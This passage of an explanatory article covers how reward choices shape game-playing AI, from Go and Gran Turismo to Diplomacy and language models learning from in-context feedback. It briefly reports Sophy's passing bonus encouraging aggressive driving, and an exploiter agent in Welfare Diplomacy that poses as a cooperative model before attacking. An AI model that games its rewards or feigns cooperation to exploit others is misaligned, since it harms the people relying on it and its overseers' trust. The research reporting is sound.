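Leela Zero Score also would not sacrifice a few stones for a better final result, and it failed to foresee its opponent's sacrifices. This fault is harder to attribute to the reward, because a sacrifice that gains more points than it loses increases the margin too, so a good margin player would make it. The program was therefore probably weak at collecting points as well as at winning, although the ratings and the match result can't confirm this because they count only wins.

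Part of the trouble may be scale. On the program's scale from −1 to 1, a half-point win and a half-point loss are only 1/81 (about 0.012) apart, whereas for a program trained on wins they are at opposite ends. An error of one point in the predicted score can therefore turn a win into a loss. Leela Zero's search also adds a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. Its programmers designed that bonus for winning chances, so it may have had too much influence when moves differed by only 0.01 or 0.02.

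The 1,500 points are also only a rough measure of how much the margin reward weakened play. The comparison rests on one training run on a small board, and SAI differed in other ways. It had extra information about the position as input, it played some training games from unbalanced positions with an adjusted komi, and in the run used for comparison each new network replaced the previous one without having to pass a test. Leela Zero Score's networks did have to pass a test, which may have held them back because it would reject a network that won by more points but no more often. The experiment shows that this way of training on the margin works badly, but other ways might work better.

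### Predicting the score without playing for it

The weak result is surprising in one respect, since a margin gives a program more information to learn from than a win or loss alone. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which gets much of this benefit by predicting the score while still playing mainly to win.

KataGo's network predicts the winner, as AlphaGo's does, but also the final score and which player will own each point on the board. Suppose the network misjudges one corner and loses the game because of it. The result doesn't show where the mistake was. A map of who owned each point at the end does, so training can assign credit by location rather than by time and correct the network's judgement of that corner.

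Wu tested the extra predictions by training without them for about two days. That run finished 190 Elo points lower than the full version, which reached that lower rating 1.65 times as fast. He removed the score and ownership map predictions together, so the gain may come mostly from the map.

KataGo also includes the score in its reward, but only as a small part. If x is the final margin, the program maximises the average of

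u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

where sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin that the network expects when the search begins. Wu set c to 0.5 at first and to 0.4 after two days. The arctangent curve is steepest at x₀ and flattens out on both sides. With c at 0.5, x₀ at 0 and a 19×19 board, winning by 1 point adds about 0.02 to the reward, winning by 19 adds 0.25, and no margin can add more than 0.5. A remote chance of an enormous win therefore can't dominate the average as it did in Leela Zero Score.

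Centring the curve on x₀ keeps KataGo from playing carelessly when it is ahead. If it expects to win by 30 points, one point more or less changes the reward by about 0.017, compared with 0.005 without the centring. A percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02, so KataGo will give up slightly less than one percentage point of winning chance to gain a point on the score, and less than that for points far from the expected score.

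Wu added this term to make KataGo better at analysing people's games and at playing with a handicap, and doesn't claim that it made KataGo stronger. KataGo needs the score prediction to calculate the term, so the run without the extra predictions probably lacked the term too.

A more recent program uses a similar compromise on the full 19×19 board. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained QZero with the reward

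r = ±(5 + 2 × log₁₀(1 + margin))

which is positive for a win and negative for a loss. A 9-point win earns 7 and a 99-point win only 9. The margin term is there to encourage active play, because earlier programs stopped fighting for every point once the outcome was hard to reverse. In the first phase of training, the network learned from plain wins and losses, worth 5 and −5.

QZero, which never searches ahead, reached the rank of 5 dan on an online platform for human players after five months of training on seven graphics processors. Liu and Wang estimate that rank at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo points and compare it with about 2,200 for AlphaGo's network without search. A reward that includes the margin can therefore produce a strong player on a full-sized board. But Liu and Wang call the margin term optional and did not train a version without it, so its effect on QZero's strength is unknown.

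The table shows what the moves from the first example are worth under each reward, with KataGo's x₀ set to 0.

| Reward | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Margin in points | 0.80 | 11.00 |
| KataGo | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| QZero | 4.48 | 3.23 |

Both compromises favour the safer move A here. If B won 85% of the time instead of 70%, both would favour B, while a pure win-loss reward would still favour A.

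### Pretending to be less far ahead

SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, can play for a larger margin even though it has learned only from wins and losses. It does this by estimating how likely it would be to win if it had more or fewer points. The estimate is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(m + x)))

where m is the margin the network expects, including komi, and x is a number of imaginary bonus points. This gives an S-shaped curve that passes 50% where the imaginary points exactly cancel the lead. The network also estimates β, which sets how steep the curve is. A high β means that the score is almost settled.

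Suppose m is 10 and β is 1. The estimated chance of winning is 99.995%, and a careless move that loses 3 points lowers it only to 99.91%, so the program can hardly detect the mistake. If the program first subtracts 10 imaginary points, the position looks even, and the same mistake lowers the chance from 50% to 4.7%.

A single result can't reveal both m and β, so the researchers had SAI play with many values of komi. About a third of its training games began from a position in the middle of an earlier game, with the komi changed to make that position even. The network could then learn what a large lead was worth without playing strange games from an empty board.

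Morandin and colleagues tested several versions of this idea on a 9×9 board in 2019. In each version, SAI averages its chance of winning over a range of imaginary points, which are negative when it is ahead and positive when it is behind. The table shows how three networks did with one strong setting, each playing against an ordinary copy of itself.

| When SAI uses imaginary points | Wins as Black | Wins as White | Average margin of wins as White |
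|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| Always | 0.8% | 50.8% | 16.5 |
| Only if its chance of winning is above 50% | 26.8% | 52.5% | 22.2 |
| Only if its chance of winning is above 70% | 28.7% | 60.0% | 17.1 |

Black wins almost no games in the second row because it starts slightly behind. These games used a komi of 7.5 points, and SAI estimates the fair value at 7. With imaginary bonus points, the program plays as if the game were even and accepts a narrow loss when it should be taking risks. Using imaginary points only when ahead removes nearly all of this harm. White's larger margins still come with fewer wins, though results varied a good deal among the three networks.

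Against a much weaker opponent, SAI gave up very few wins to get larger margins. With a milder setting, used only when SAI was ahead, the networks won 95.5% of their games as White, down from 97.2%, and their average winning margin rose from 7.5 to 23.5 points.

Imaginary bonus points can also help a player who is behind, if the opponent is weak enough. In one test, the weaker network began with two extra stones, partly offset by the normal komi. Two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of these games with their ordinary setting. With a moderate number of imaginary points, those two won 12% and 22.5%, while the third showed no clear change. A weak opponent will probably make mistakes, so it can be better to play solidly and wait for them than to try a desperate gamble, which makes sense when the opponent won't make any.

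To find out whether people would notice the difference, the researchers had Leela Zero and SAI each play 200 games against the same weak network. Leela Zero won all 200, and SAI, set to play for a larger margin, won 194. Two strong amateurs then examined 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had played. They estimated the average margin at 6.3 points for Leela Zero and 16.0 for SAI. They found no poor moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 wins and 18 of SAI's. The sample included only wins, so it left out the six games SAI lost.

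### Ranking results instead of measuring them

KataGo's c and QZero's logarithm both set an exchange rate between winning and points, and someone has to choose it. Schmidt and colleagues tried to avoid that choice. Their designer only has to say which of any two results is better, and the reward depends on how a result ranks among recent ones. If f is the fraction of recent self-play games that ended worse for the same side, the reward is

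r = 2f − 1

so a win that beats 70% of recent results earns 0.4. As the agent improves and such wins become common, the same win earns less. Because the reward keeps changing, the network predicts the result itself, and the program converts that prediction into a reward using the latest ranking.

A narrow win therefore earns hardly more than a narrow loss, because the two rank close together. Suppose a 10-point loss beats 20% of recent results, a 1-point loss 48%, a 1-point win 50% and a 20-point win 90%. Move A is then worth about 0 and move B 0.38, so the agent chooses move B, the riskier one, as it would with a pure margin reward.

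Schmidt and colleagues therefore offer a version with a bonus for winning. It treats each game as half of an imaginary two-game match in which the players swap sides. A player who wins both games gets 1 point, but a player who comes out ahead only on a tie-break, such as the size of the wins, gets a smaller amount, α. If half of the recent games were losses, B is still better when α is 0.5 (0.29 to 0.20), but A is better when α is 0.2 (0.32 to 0.24). The designer therefore still has to choose how much winning on the tie-break is worth relative to winning both games.

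Schmidt and colleagues tested the method on a small game with two chess kings on a 3×9 board. Each player tries to reach the far side or capture the other king, and a faster win or a slower loss counts as a better result. Agents trained only on wins and losses often delayed their wins, and even at the end of training they didn't hold out as long as possible in lost positions. The agent trained on rankings started slowly, because it had no earlier results for comparison, but then learned to play perfectly. Agents with a hand-made reward for speed also learned to play perfectly. Schmidt and colleagues suggest Go as a next step, but their experiment graded speed, not points, so it doesn't show whether rankings would have worked for Leela Zero Score.

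### When the rules count the points

In Go, a half-point win is as good as any other, but in some other games the number of points won matters. In DouDizhu, a popular Chinese card game, one player, the Landlord, plays against two Peasants, and the first player to get rid of all their cards wins for their side. The basic stake is 1 point, which doubles whenever somebody plays a *bomb* (four cards of the same rank or both jokers). A bomb beats every ordinary combination.

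In *DouZero*, Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained one set of agents on wins and losses and another on points. The agents trained on wins played bombs aggressively, even in games they went on to lose. A bomb lets a player take control and choose what to lead next. It also doubles the stake, but that doesn't affect the reward if only winning counts. The agents trained on points were much more cautious, since a badly timed bomb doubles the loss.

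The table shows how both did against DeltaDou, an earlier program about as good as top human players, over 10,000 deals that the programs played from both sides.

| DouZero's training reward | Games won | Average points gained per game |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 58.6% | 0.15 |
| Points | 52.5% | 0.26 |

Each version did better on the measure it was trained for. When the two played each other, the points-trained version won only about 44% of the games but gained about 0.07 points per game. Which version is better depends on the scoring rules, and Zha and colleagues recommend adjusting the reward to match them.

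DouZero had no obvious trouble learning from points, unlike Leela Zero Score. One likely reason is that the smallest win in DouDizhu scores 1 and the smallest loss scores -1, so even the narrowest win is worth 2 points more than a loss. DouZero also doesn't search, so it never averages over hypothetical continuations in which one side wins by a huge amount.

Poker played for money is an even clearer case for rewarding the margin. A player who wins nine pots of 10 chips and loses one of 200 has won 90% of the hands but is 110 chips down. An agent rewarded for winning hands would hardly ever fold, because folding always loses the hand. Good players, however, fold most of their hands to avoid larger losses. The exception is a tournament, where players can't cash in their chips and the prizes depend on the order in which players are knocked out.

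## What changes when feedback depends on the other players?

In a poker tournament, the value of a player's chips depends on how many the other players have. Feedback that depends on other players in this way is relative. It can be a win or loss against an opponent, a comparison with other players' scores, or a ranking of several players.

*PyTAG* (Balla, Long and colleagues, 2024) presents software that lets reinforcement-learning agents play modern tabletop games. Its training rewards include three that depend on the other players. "Terminal" is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. "Leader" is the gap between the player's score and the highest score, and "Ordinal" is the player's place in the ranking. A fourth reward, "Score", counts only the player's own points.

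### Three players and a gamble

Suppose three players have 50, 40 and 35 points, and only the player with 40 still has a turn. That player can take a safe 5 points and stay second. Or they can gamble, with a 40% chance of gaining 20 points and finishing first and a 60% chance of losing 10 and finishing last.

| Reward | Safe 5 points | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 5 | 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 |
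| Own score minus the best rival's | −5 | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 |
| 1 for first place, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 for first, 0.5 for second, 0 for third | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The winner-takes-all prize favours the gamble, but plain points do not. The score difference gives the same answer as plain points because neither choice changes the leader's score. If second place also earns a prize, the player should gamble only when that prize is below 0.4. Researchers who report that an agent learned from its rank therefore also need to give the value of each rank.

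Now suppose the player also has a card that takes 12 points from the leader and does nothing else. It earns 0 points, so it is the worst of the three options by points gained. But it is the best by any of the relative rewards, because the player finishes first with 40 points against 38 and 35. Relative feedback can therefore reward a player as much for lowering a rival's score as for raising their own.

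### Zero-sum and general-sum games

A game is *zero-sum* if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player gains, the others lose. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Payoffs with any other fixed total create the same conflict, such as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. In a *general-sum* game the total can change, so the players can all gain or all lose.

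The same game can be zero-sum or not, depending on the reward. Two drivers rewarded for fast laps can both do well, but if only the gap between them counts, one driver's gain is the other's loss. OpenAI made its Dota 2 rewards zero-sum by subtracting the rival team's average reward from each player's.

In a zero-sum game with three or more players, two can both gain at the expense of a third, so alliances make sense, whereas in a two-player game no agreement can help both sides. This makes planning ahead harder. A program with one opponent can assume that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. With several opponents, it has to make assumptions about their goals. One standard search method assumes that all players try to maximise their own scores, and another assumes that all the others have joined forces against the program.

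### A moving target

An agent that plays Space Invaders alone can look for the best policy because the rules governing the aliens stay the same. When an agent has opponents, the best policy depends on how they play, and they may change how they play in response. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) point out in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* that no policy is then best overall.

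Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always chooses paper wins 50% of the throws and loses 25%. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, that player averages 0.25 per throw. Choosing each move at random with equal probability is sounder because no opponent can beat it in the long run, but it averages 0 against everybody. The player who always chooses paper earns more until the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

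Some learning algorithms track their opponents. *Fictitious play*, one of the oldest, counts the opponent's past moves, predicts that future moves will follow the same frequencies, and chooses the best reply. Q-learning, on which DQN builds, treats the opponent as part of an unpredictable environment. Zawadzki and colleagues compared a range of algorithms on a large collection of two-player games in which the players face the same choice many times. Q-learning did better than many newer and more complicated algorithms designed for several agents. So learning against opponents who change their play doesn't necessarily require a special method, at least in small games.

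In self-play, the opponent changes as the agent learns, because the agent plays against versions of itself. Balla and colleagues trained their PyTAG agents for a million steps against a pool of the agents' ten latest saved versions. They added a version every 100,000 steps and chose the newest as the opponent half the time. In most games, the agents' win rate stayed near 50%, as is normal in self-play, so they also looked at other measures.

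In Diamant, players go deeper into a cave to collect treasure, and a trap can take everything they haven't yet carried back to camp. The agents' scores rose during self-play, which suggests that they were learning. Exploding Kittens, a card game in which drawing the wrong card can eliminate a player, has no score, so Balla and colleagues tested the agents against other programs. After training, the agents won about half of their two-player games against a player that chose moves at random. They won about 30% against Monte Carlo tree search, with no visible improvement during training. In tic-tac-toe, the self-play win rate fell to almost zero as the agents got better, because skilled players draw with each other.

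Self-play also gives the agent a curriculum, because its opponent improves along with it. In Diamant, the gap between the winner's score and the learner's shrank during training, which Balla and colleagues take as a sign that the opponents were about the right strength. The same group's earlier work on tic-tac-toe compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Agents trained against a random player won 96% of their games against it, and agents trained against a program that looks one move ahead won all of theirs, but what they learned did not carry over to games against the tree search. The self-play agent beat both simple opponents and drew about 90% of its games with the tree search.

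In self-play, an agent can also keep defeating its earlier versions without getting stronger, because strategies can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in a league of opponents with different objectives partly to avoid this.

### The same agents with two rewards

For games with a score, Balla and colleagues trained one set of agents on the relative Terminal reward and another on the absolute Score reward. The table shows how often the agents won. In a four-player game, a player as good as the others would win 25% of the time.

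| Game and number of players | Against random play: trained on wins | Against random play: trained on points | Against tree search: trained on wins | Against tree search: trained on points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamant, 2 | 72% | 56% | 26% | 13% |
| Diamant, 4 | 50% | 33% | 13% | 7% |
| Love Letter, 2 | 80% | 75% | 17% | 16% |
| Love Letter, 4 | 28% | 42% | 1% | 3% |
| Sushi Go!, 2 | 53% | 81% | 0% | 1% |
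| Sushi Go!, 4 | 27% | 76% | 13% | 5% |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 | 23% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In Sushi Go! and Dots and Boxes, agents that learned from their own points won far more often against random play than agents that learned from wins and losses. The two rewards also differ in timing and granularity, so this doesn't mean that absolute feedback is better in itself. In Dots and Boxes, players draw lines on a grid and earn a point for each box they complete. Balla and colleagues attribute the win-loss agents' poor result in this game partly to how rarely they received a reward.

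Diamant showed the opposite result, even though the points reward had the same advantages there. A likely reason is that an agent rewarded only for winning should gamble when it is behind, as in Go, and in Diamant that means staying in the cave. Balla and colleagues say that Diamant requires players to take risks, but they don't compare how often the two kinds of agent left the cave early, so this explanation is a guess. Each figure also comes from only about 100 games. The researchers did not test the Leader and Ordinal rewards.

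### Overtaking in Gran Turismo

A racing agent gives clearer evidence that relative feedback can increase risk-taking. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI developed for a realistic PlayStation racing game. The agent's main reward was how far it had advanced along the track's centre line since the last step. It lost reward for leaving the course, hitting a wall or, on most tracks, letting its tyres slip. These rewards and penalties did not depend on other cars, and they were enough to make the agent faster than the best human players on all three tracks in the study.

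They were not enough to make it win races. Behind a fast opponent, the agent learned to follow, since it could cover the track quickly that way without risking a crash. The researchers therefore added a reward for passing. For each opponent up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, the agent received

bonus = old distance to the opponent − new distance to the opponent

at every step, where the distance is positive if the opponent is ahead and negative if it is behind. If an opponent goes from 6 metres ahead to 2 metres ahead, the bonus is 4. If the agent then passes and gets 3 metres in front, it earns another 2 − (−3) = 5. If the opponent wins back those 9 metres, the agent loses 9. As with potential-based shaping, the agent can't profit from dropping back and overtaking again and again.

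The bonus is the same whether the agent speeds up or the opponent slows down, so it would also reward the agent for knocking an opponent off the track. Wurman and colleagues added collision penalties to counter this. One applied to any collision, regardless of fault. Another applied to running into the car in front, and grew with the square of the speed difference. On the fastest track, where raising the general penalty had made the agent timid, they added a third for collisions that looked unsporting.

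Without parts of these penalties, the agent became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and race stewards judged its driving much too unsportsmanlike. Earlier attempts to assign blame for each collision had also produced overly aggressive agents. These tests don't show how much of the aggression came from the passing bonus, because an agent rewarded only for getting round the track quickly may also push others out of the way.

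The choice of training opponents also mattered. An agent that trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. Training against copies of itself was not enough either, because human drivers may brake a fraction of a second earlier before a difficult corner, and an agent used to its own timing would hit them from behind and get a penalty. The researchers used a mixture of earlier agents and built-in drivers.

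Some skills also need an opponent in the right place. To make a slingshot pass, a car follows close behind another on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out. If the car in front always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. Wurman and colleagues set up situations like this, with simple programs steering the other cars.

In July 2021, four copies of the agent lost a team event to four of the world's best players, 86 points to 70. After changes to the training, the network and the mix of opponents, they won the October rematch 104 to 52. The eight finishing places earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, with double points in the last race. The agent had never received a reward for its finishing place. Such a reward would have had little effect, because the agent made ten decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.9896, which leaves a reward one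 minute away with about 0.2% of its value. The passing bonus gave the agent immediate feedback on how it was doing against its rivals.

This short horizon may have hurt the agent's tactics. The agent took the first chance to overtake on a straight, even if that left the other car enough room to pass it again. It also tried hard to pass cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, when a human might have waited.

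Later work suggests that a passing reward is a natural choice for this game. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that automatically generated rewards generally covered the same things as Sophy's: progress, collisions, leaving the track and passing.

### How to score a draw in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European great power. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first player to hold 18 wins. All players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win, but winning without help is almost impossible. Experienced players often join forces to stop a leader, so many games end in a draw.

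There are several ways to divide the points for a draw. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe the two most common. In *draw-size scoring*, all surviving players get equal shares. In *sum-of-squares scoring*, a player with C centres gets

share = C² / (sum of the squares of all players' centres)

The forum user teccles suggested in *Scoring systems* (2020) leaving out the squares, which makes each player's share proportional to their number of centres. The table applies all three rules to an example from the blog series *Tournament Scoring* (2020).

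| Power | Centres | Draw-size | Proportional | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 12 | 25% | 35.3% | 45.9% |
| Russia | 9 | 25% | 26.5% | 25.8% |
| Turkey | 8 | 25% | 23.5% | 20.4% |
| Italy | 5 | 25% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

Suppose Turkey now captures all five of Italy's centres. Russia still has nine, but its share of the score rises to 33.3% under draw-size scoring because only three players survive. Its share stays at 26.5% under proportional scoring and falls to 20.6% under sum of squares. Russia should therefore help Turkey under the first rule, ignore the attack under the second and defend Italy under the third.

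The scoring rule also changes how much risk England should take. Suppose England can accept the draw or try to win outright. If it tries and fails, another power wins and England gets nothing. England should try if its chance of success is above 25% under draw-size scoring, but it needs a chance of almost 46% under sum of squares.

Experienced players describe similar effects. According to the blog post *How to Play Diplomacy* (2018), draw-based scoring leads people to play negatively and aim only to survive, while scoring by centres makes play more natural but also more opportunistic. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* notes that players can improve a shared result by eliminating anyone the alliance doesn't need. A participant in the forum thread *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* objects that sharing a draw encourages such eliminations only if players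 see the result as zero-sum, which they have no reason to do unless somebody keeps a ranking across games. These are hobby players' opinions rather than experimental results, but they agree with the arithmetic.

Other tournaments reward rank. Another post in the *Tournament Scoring* (2020) series describes C-Diplo, which gives a player in a drawn game 1 point for taking part, 1 for each centre, 38 for having the most centres and 14 for having the second most. In the example, England would get 51 points and Russia 24, though England has only three more centres.

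Researchers who build Diplomacy agents from language models use different scoring rules. *DipLLM* (2025) uses sum of squares, while *Richelieu* (2024) uses a version of C-Diplo that gives 93 points for an outright win and 37 for having the most centres in a draw. If a failed attempt to win would end in defeat, which scores one point, the leader under this version should try to win when its chance of success is above 39%.

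Gray and colleagues trained their program, SearchBot, on sum-of-squares scores and used its predicted sum-of-squares score to decide when to offer a draw, but they tested it mostly with draw-size scoring. In 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website, without messages between players, it averaged 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for an average player. When the researchers rescored all the games by sum of squares, its average rose to 30.9%. One would expect this of an agent that had learned to collect centres instead of reducing the number of survivors. But they did not train a version on draw-size scores, so nobody knows whether such a version would have played differently.

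### Sound play against weak rivals

Volz and Naujoks expected relative feedback to favour players who react to their rivals' weaknesses. Gray and colleagues provide some evidence for this by comparing SearchBot with a program built to exploit its opponents.

Both programs start from a network that imitates human players. The exploiting program, BRBot, chooses the orders that would earn the most if the other six powers played like that network. SearchBot accounts for the other powers also looking for better orders. It makes a short list of likely orders for each power, then simulates hundreds or thousands of rounds in which all seven adjust their choices. After each round, it calculates a *regret* for every option by adding up how much more that option would have earned than the power's mix of choices in each round so far. Each power then chooses among its options in proportion to their positive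 regrets. If three options have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it chooses them 75%, 25% and 0% of the time.

Against six copies of the imitation network, BRBot scored 69% and SearchBot 53%. BRBot also did better against two older programs. But a single BRBot among six SearchBots scored 11%, less than an equal share of 14.3%, while a single SearchBot among six BRBots scored 17%. An evaluator who used only the weaker opponents would have ranked BRBot above SearchBot, which is the wrong order for games between the two.

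SearchBot was also hard for people to exploit. The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention played 35 games against six copies of each of three programs. They averaged 39.1% against an older program called DipNet, 22.5% against the imitation network and 5.7% against SearchBot. However, Gray and colleagues trained an agent specifically to beat a faster imitation of SearchBot, and that agent scored at least 42%. SearchBot itself is probably much harder to beat, but it was too slow to train an agent against directly.

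### When everyone can gain

Players who can talk to each other may be able to limit a stronger rival, even in a zero-sum game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested language models by having each play France against six copies of a smaller model. When the players could not send messages, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Kimi-K2 on the researchers' game score. When they could negotiate, the difference was only 0.65 points, which could easily have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that o3 did better when no agreements constrained it.

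*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the goal of Diplomacy. Each winter, a player gets one Welfare Point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units. A player with six centres earns nothing that year if it has six units, but four points if it has two. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible, whatever the others get. All seven players can gain at once by disarming, so the game is general-sum.

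Disarming is dangerous if others keep their armies. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified map with at least six players, disarmament can still be stable if the other players punish any attacker by taking its centres. Everyone earns more if they all disarm earlier, but an attacker then has time to rebuild its army, so the others must be able to work together against it.

The researchers had language models, including GPT-4, play both standard Diplomacy and Welfare Diplomacy. The models took far fewer centres from each other in Welfare Diplomacy. This difference can't be attributed to the new goal alone, because the researchers also removed the victory at 18 centres and gave the models different instructions. The models played only five games under each condition.

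The models also differed in how well they cooperated. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved higher joint welfare than players that gave random orders, but many of the other models did no better than random. Even GPT-4 could be exploited. Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that at first played like GPT-4. Once the others had few units left, or after three years, it switched to a program trained on standard Diplomacy and seized their centres. Near the end, or once it held more than ten centres, it went back to playing like GPT-4, disarmed and collected points. A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The models often failed to defend themselves and continued to treat it as peaceful long after it had attacked.

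The exploiter gained Welfare Points of its own, the same absolute measure used for everyone else. Absolute feedback doesn't reward an agent for a rival's loss, but the agent can still gain by attacking a rival that has something worth taking.

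## What does a language model do with the feedback a game gives it?

GPT-4 earned Welfare Points in Diplomacy but did not train on them. It read about the game and wrote its orders, but its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, did not change during the experiment.

A program can add feedback from a game to the language model's *context*, the text that the model reads before it answers. The feedback can then affect the next move without any training, but only while it remains in the context. Feedback can also serve as a training reward, which a learning algorithm uses to make lasting changes to the model's weights so that well-rewarded moves become more likely.

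### Showing and hiding the score

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had models that can read images play 20 Atari games for 30 seconds at a time. The game paused while the model chose its next few moves. Whenever the score changed, a line of text marked the change as positive or negative, and another line reported each lost life. The text left out the size of the change, so the score feedback was as coarse as DQN's clipped rewards.

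Fu and colleagues report that these lines can help a model that has failed to notice a change in the game. In Breakout, after the player misses the ball, the screen can show no ball until the player serves again. A model that overlooks the miss can keep waiting for the ball instead of serving, unless the text includes a note about the lost life. But some models, especially weaker ones, acted on outdated text in their context even when it conflicted with the current picture.

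Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, added feedback to the prompt one kind at a time. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, had to walk across a grid to a goal square. The table shows how often they reached it in 100 episodes, with each row adding to the prompt used in the row above.

| The prompt contains | Llama, 5×5 grid | Llama, 16×16 grid | Qwen, 5×5 grid | Qwen, 16×16 grid |
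|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description and a request to reason | 98% | 94% | 92% | 97% |
| + what earlier moves did | 96% | 64% | 0% | 82% |
| + reward for each step | 93% | 63% | 63% | 89% |
| + total reward so far | 95% | 79% | 61% | 99% |
| + the model's own summary of its strategy | 33% | 0% | 88% | 69% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that feedback often confuses the models, but rewards caused little of the harm. Adding them lowered Llama's performance by at most three percentage points and improved Qwen's. The largest drops came from the record of earlier moves and from the strategy summaries. Llama never reached the goal when its prompt contained the task description and a strategy summary but no rewards. MiniGrid, the game software, normally gives a reward only at the goal, so the reward shown in the prompt was probably zero until the episode ended.

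### Do models learn from rewards in their context?

A reward is more useful if the model can compare several finished attempts. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed models their earlier attempts, each followed by a numerical reward, and asked them to try again. This method is called *in-context reinforcement learning*. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions, and a second copy scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24.

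After 50 attempts, the model had solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% for 50 independent attempts. These rewards came from the model rather than the game, but the method also worked in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments that awards points for completing parts of a task. GPT-4.1 mini finished about 20% ahead of the alternatives there. Results got worse when the researchers set all the rewards to zero.

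Kwon, Koh and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026). They gave models true rewards, flipped rewards that made the worst attempts look best, random rewards, or no rewards. In ScienceWorld, Qwen-3.5-9B improved by about the same amount in all four cases. They also tested six models on coding problems, where true rewards beat all three alternatives (flipped rewards, random rewards, and no earlier attempts) in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem.

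The models mostly seemed to imitate the examples in their context. On the coding problems, 34% of Qwen-3.5-9B's answers matched one of the programs in its context, compared with 16% when it hadn't seen them. Rewards had some effect in the right direction, as it repeated the best program in 3.0% of answers when the reward was correct and in 1.6% when that program was mislabeled as the worst. But moving the best program to the end of the list, with its correct reward, raised the figure from 3.0% to 13.2%.

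Both groups used ScienceWorld, so the type of game can't explain the disagreement. Qwen-3.5-9B is fairly small and may make less use of numbers than GPT-4.1 mini. The timing of the rewards also differed. Song and colleagues included the points at the steps that earned them, whereas the instructions that Kwon and colleagues gave their model describe a single total for each episode. A total doesn't show which actions to repeat. Song and colleagues also judged the effect of removing rewards by the best attempt so far, while Kwon and colleagues tracked the average attempt. Finally, a list of zeros marks every attempt as a failure, whereas leaving out rewards does not.

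### Feedback between attempts

Familiar games are a poor test of learning from feedback, because a model may already know how to play them. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them absurd, for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Each model played a game five or ten times, and the researchers compared its scores in the first and last few episodes.

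Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points on a normalised scale when its context included full records of earlier episodes, and by 0.3 points when it started afresh each time. Claude Opus 5 improved by 11.4 points with the records and got 5.1 points worse without them. These gains don't come from the scores alone, since the records also describe what each action did.

Shortening the records into lessons had mixed results. Full records worked best for Kimi K3, but two methods that wrote lessons did slightly better for Opus 5, with gains of 11.6 and 12.3 points. Lessons can also be wrong. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one Opus 5 agent tried one combination that failed, then got a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

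Some games leave no time to think about feedback during play. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of game, including Tetris and Snake, that kept running while the model chose a move. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per answer and averaged 1.5 points out of 100. Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second, averaged 13.5.

The researchers then had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it. After two rounds, Jev's average rose to 24.2. Instructions based only on records of failed games, which don't show what would have worked, left the average at 13.1, no better than before. The first round helped only when GPT-6.1-sol could try other moves from saved positions and Jev could test the draft instructions. Under those conditions, the average rose to 19.4.

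It isn't clear how often a model should get feedback. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve a Python program that played Atari games. The model revised the program either after every step or after a longer stretch of play. Longer stretches worked better in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while single steps worked better in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. Nie and colleagues suggest that longer stretches may help in Space Invaders because the effects of moving and shooting appear later. But single steps did better in Seaquest, where the points for rescuing divers also come late.

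### Adjusting the odds from outside

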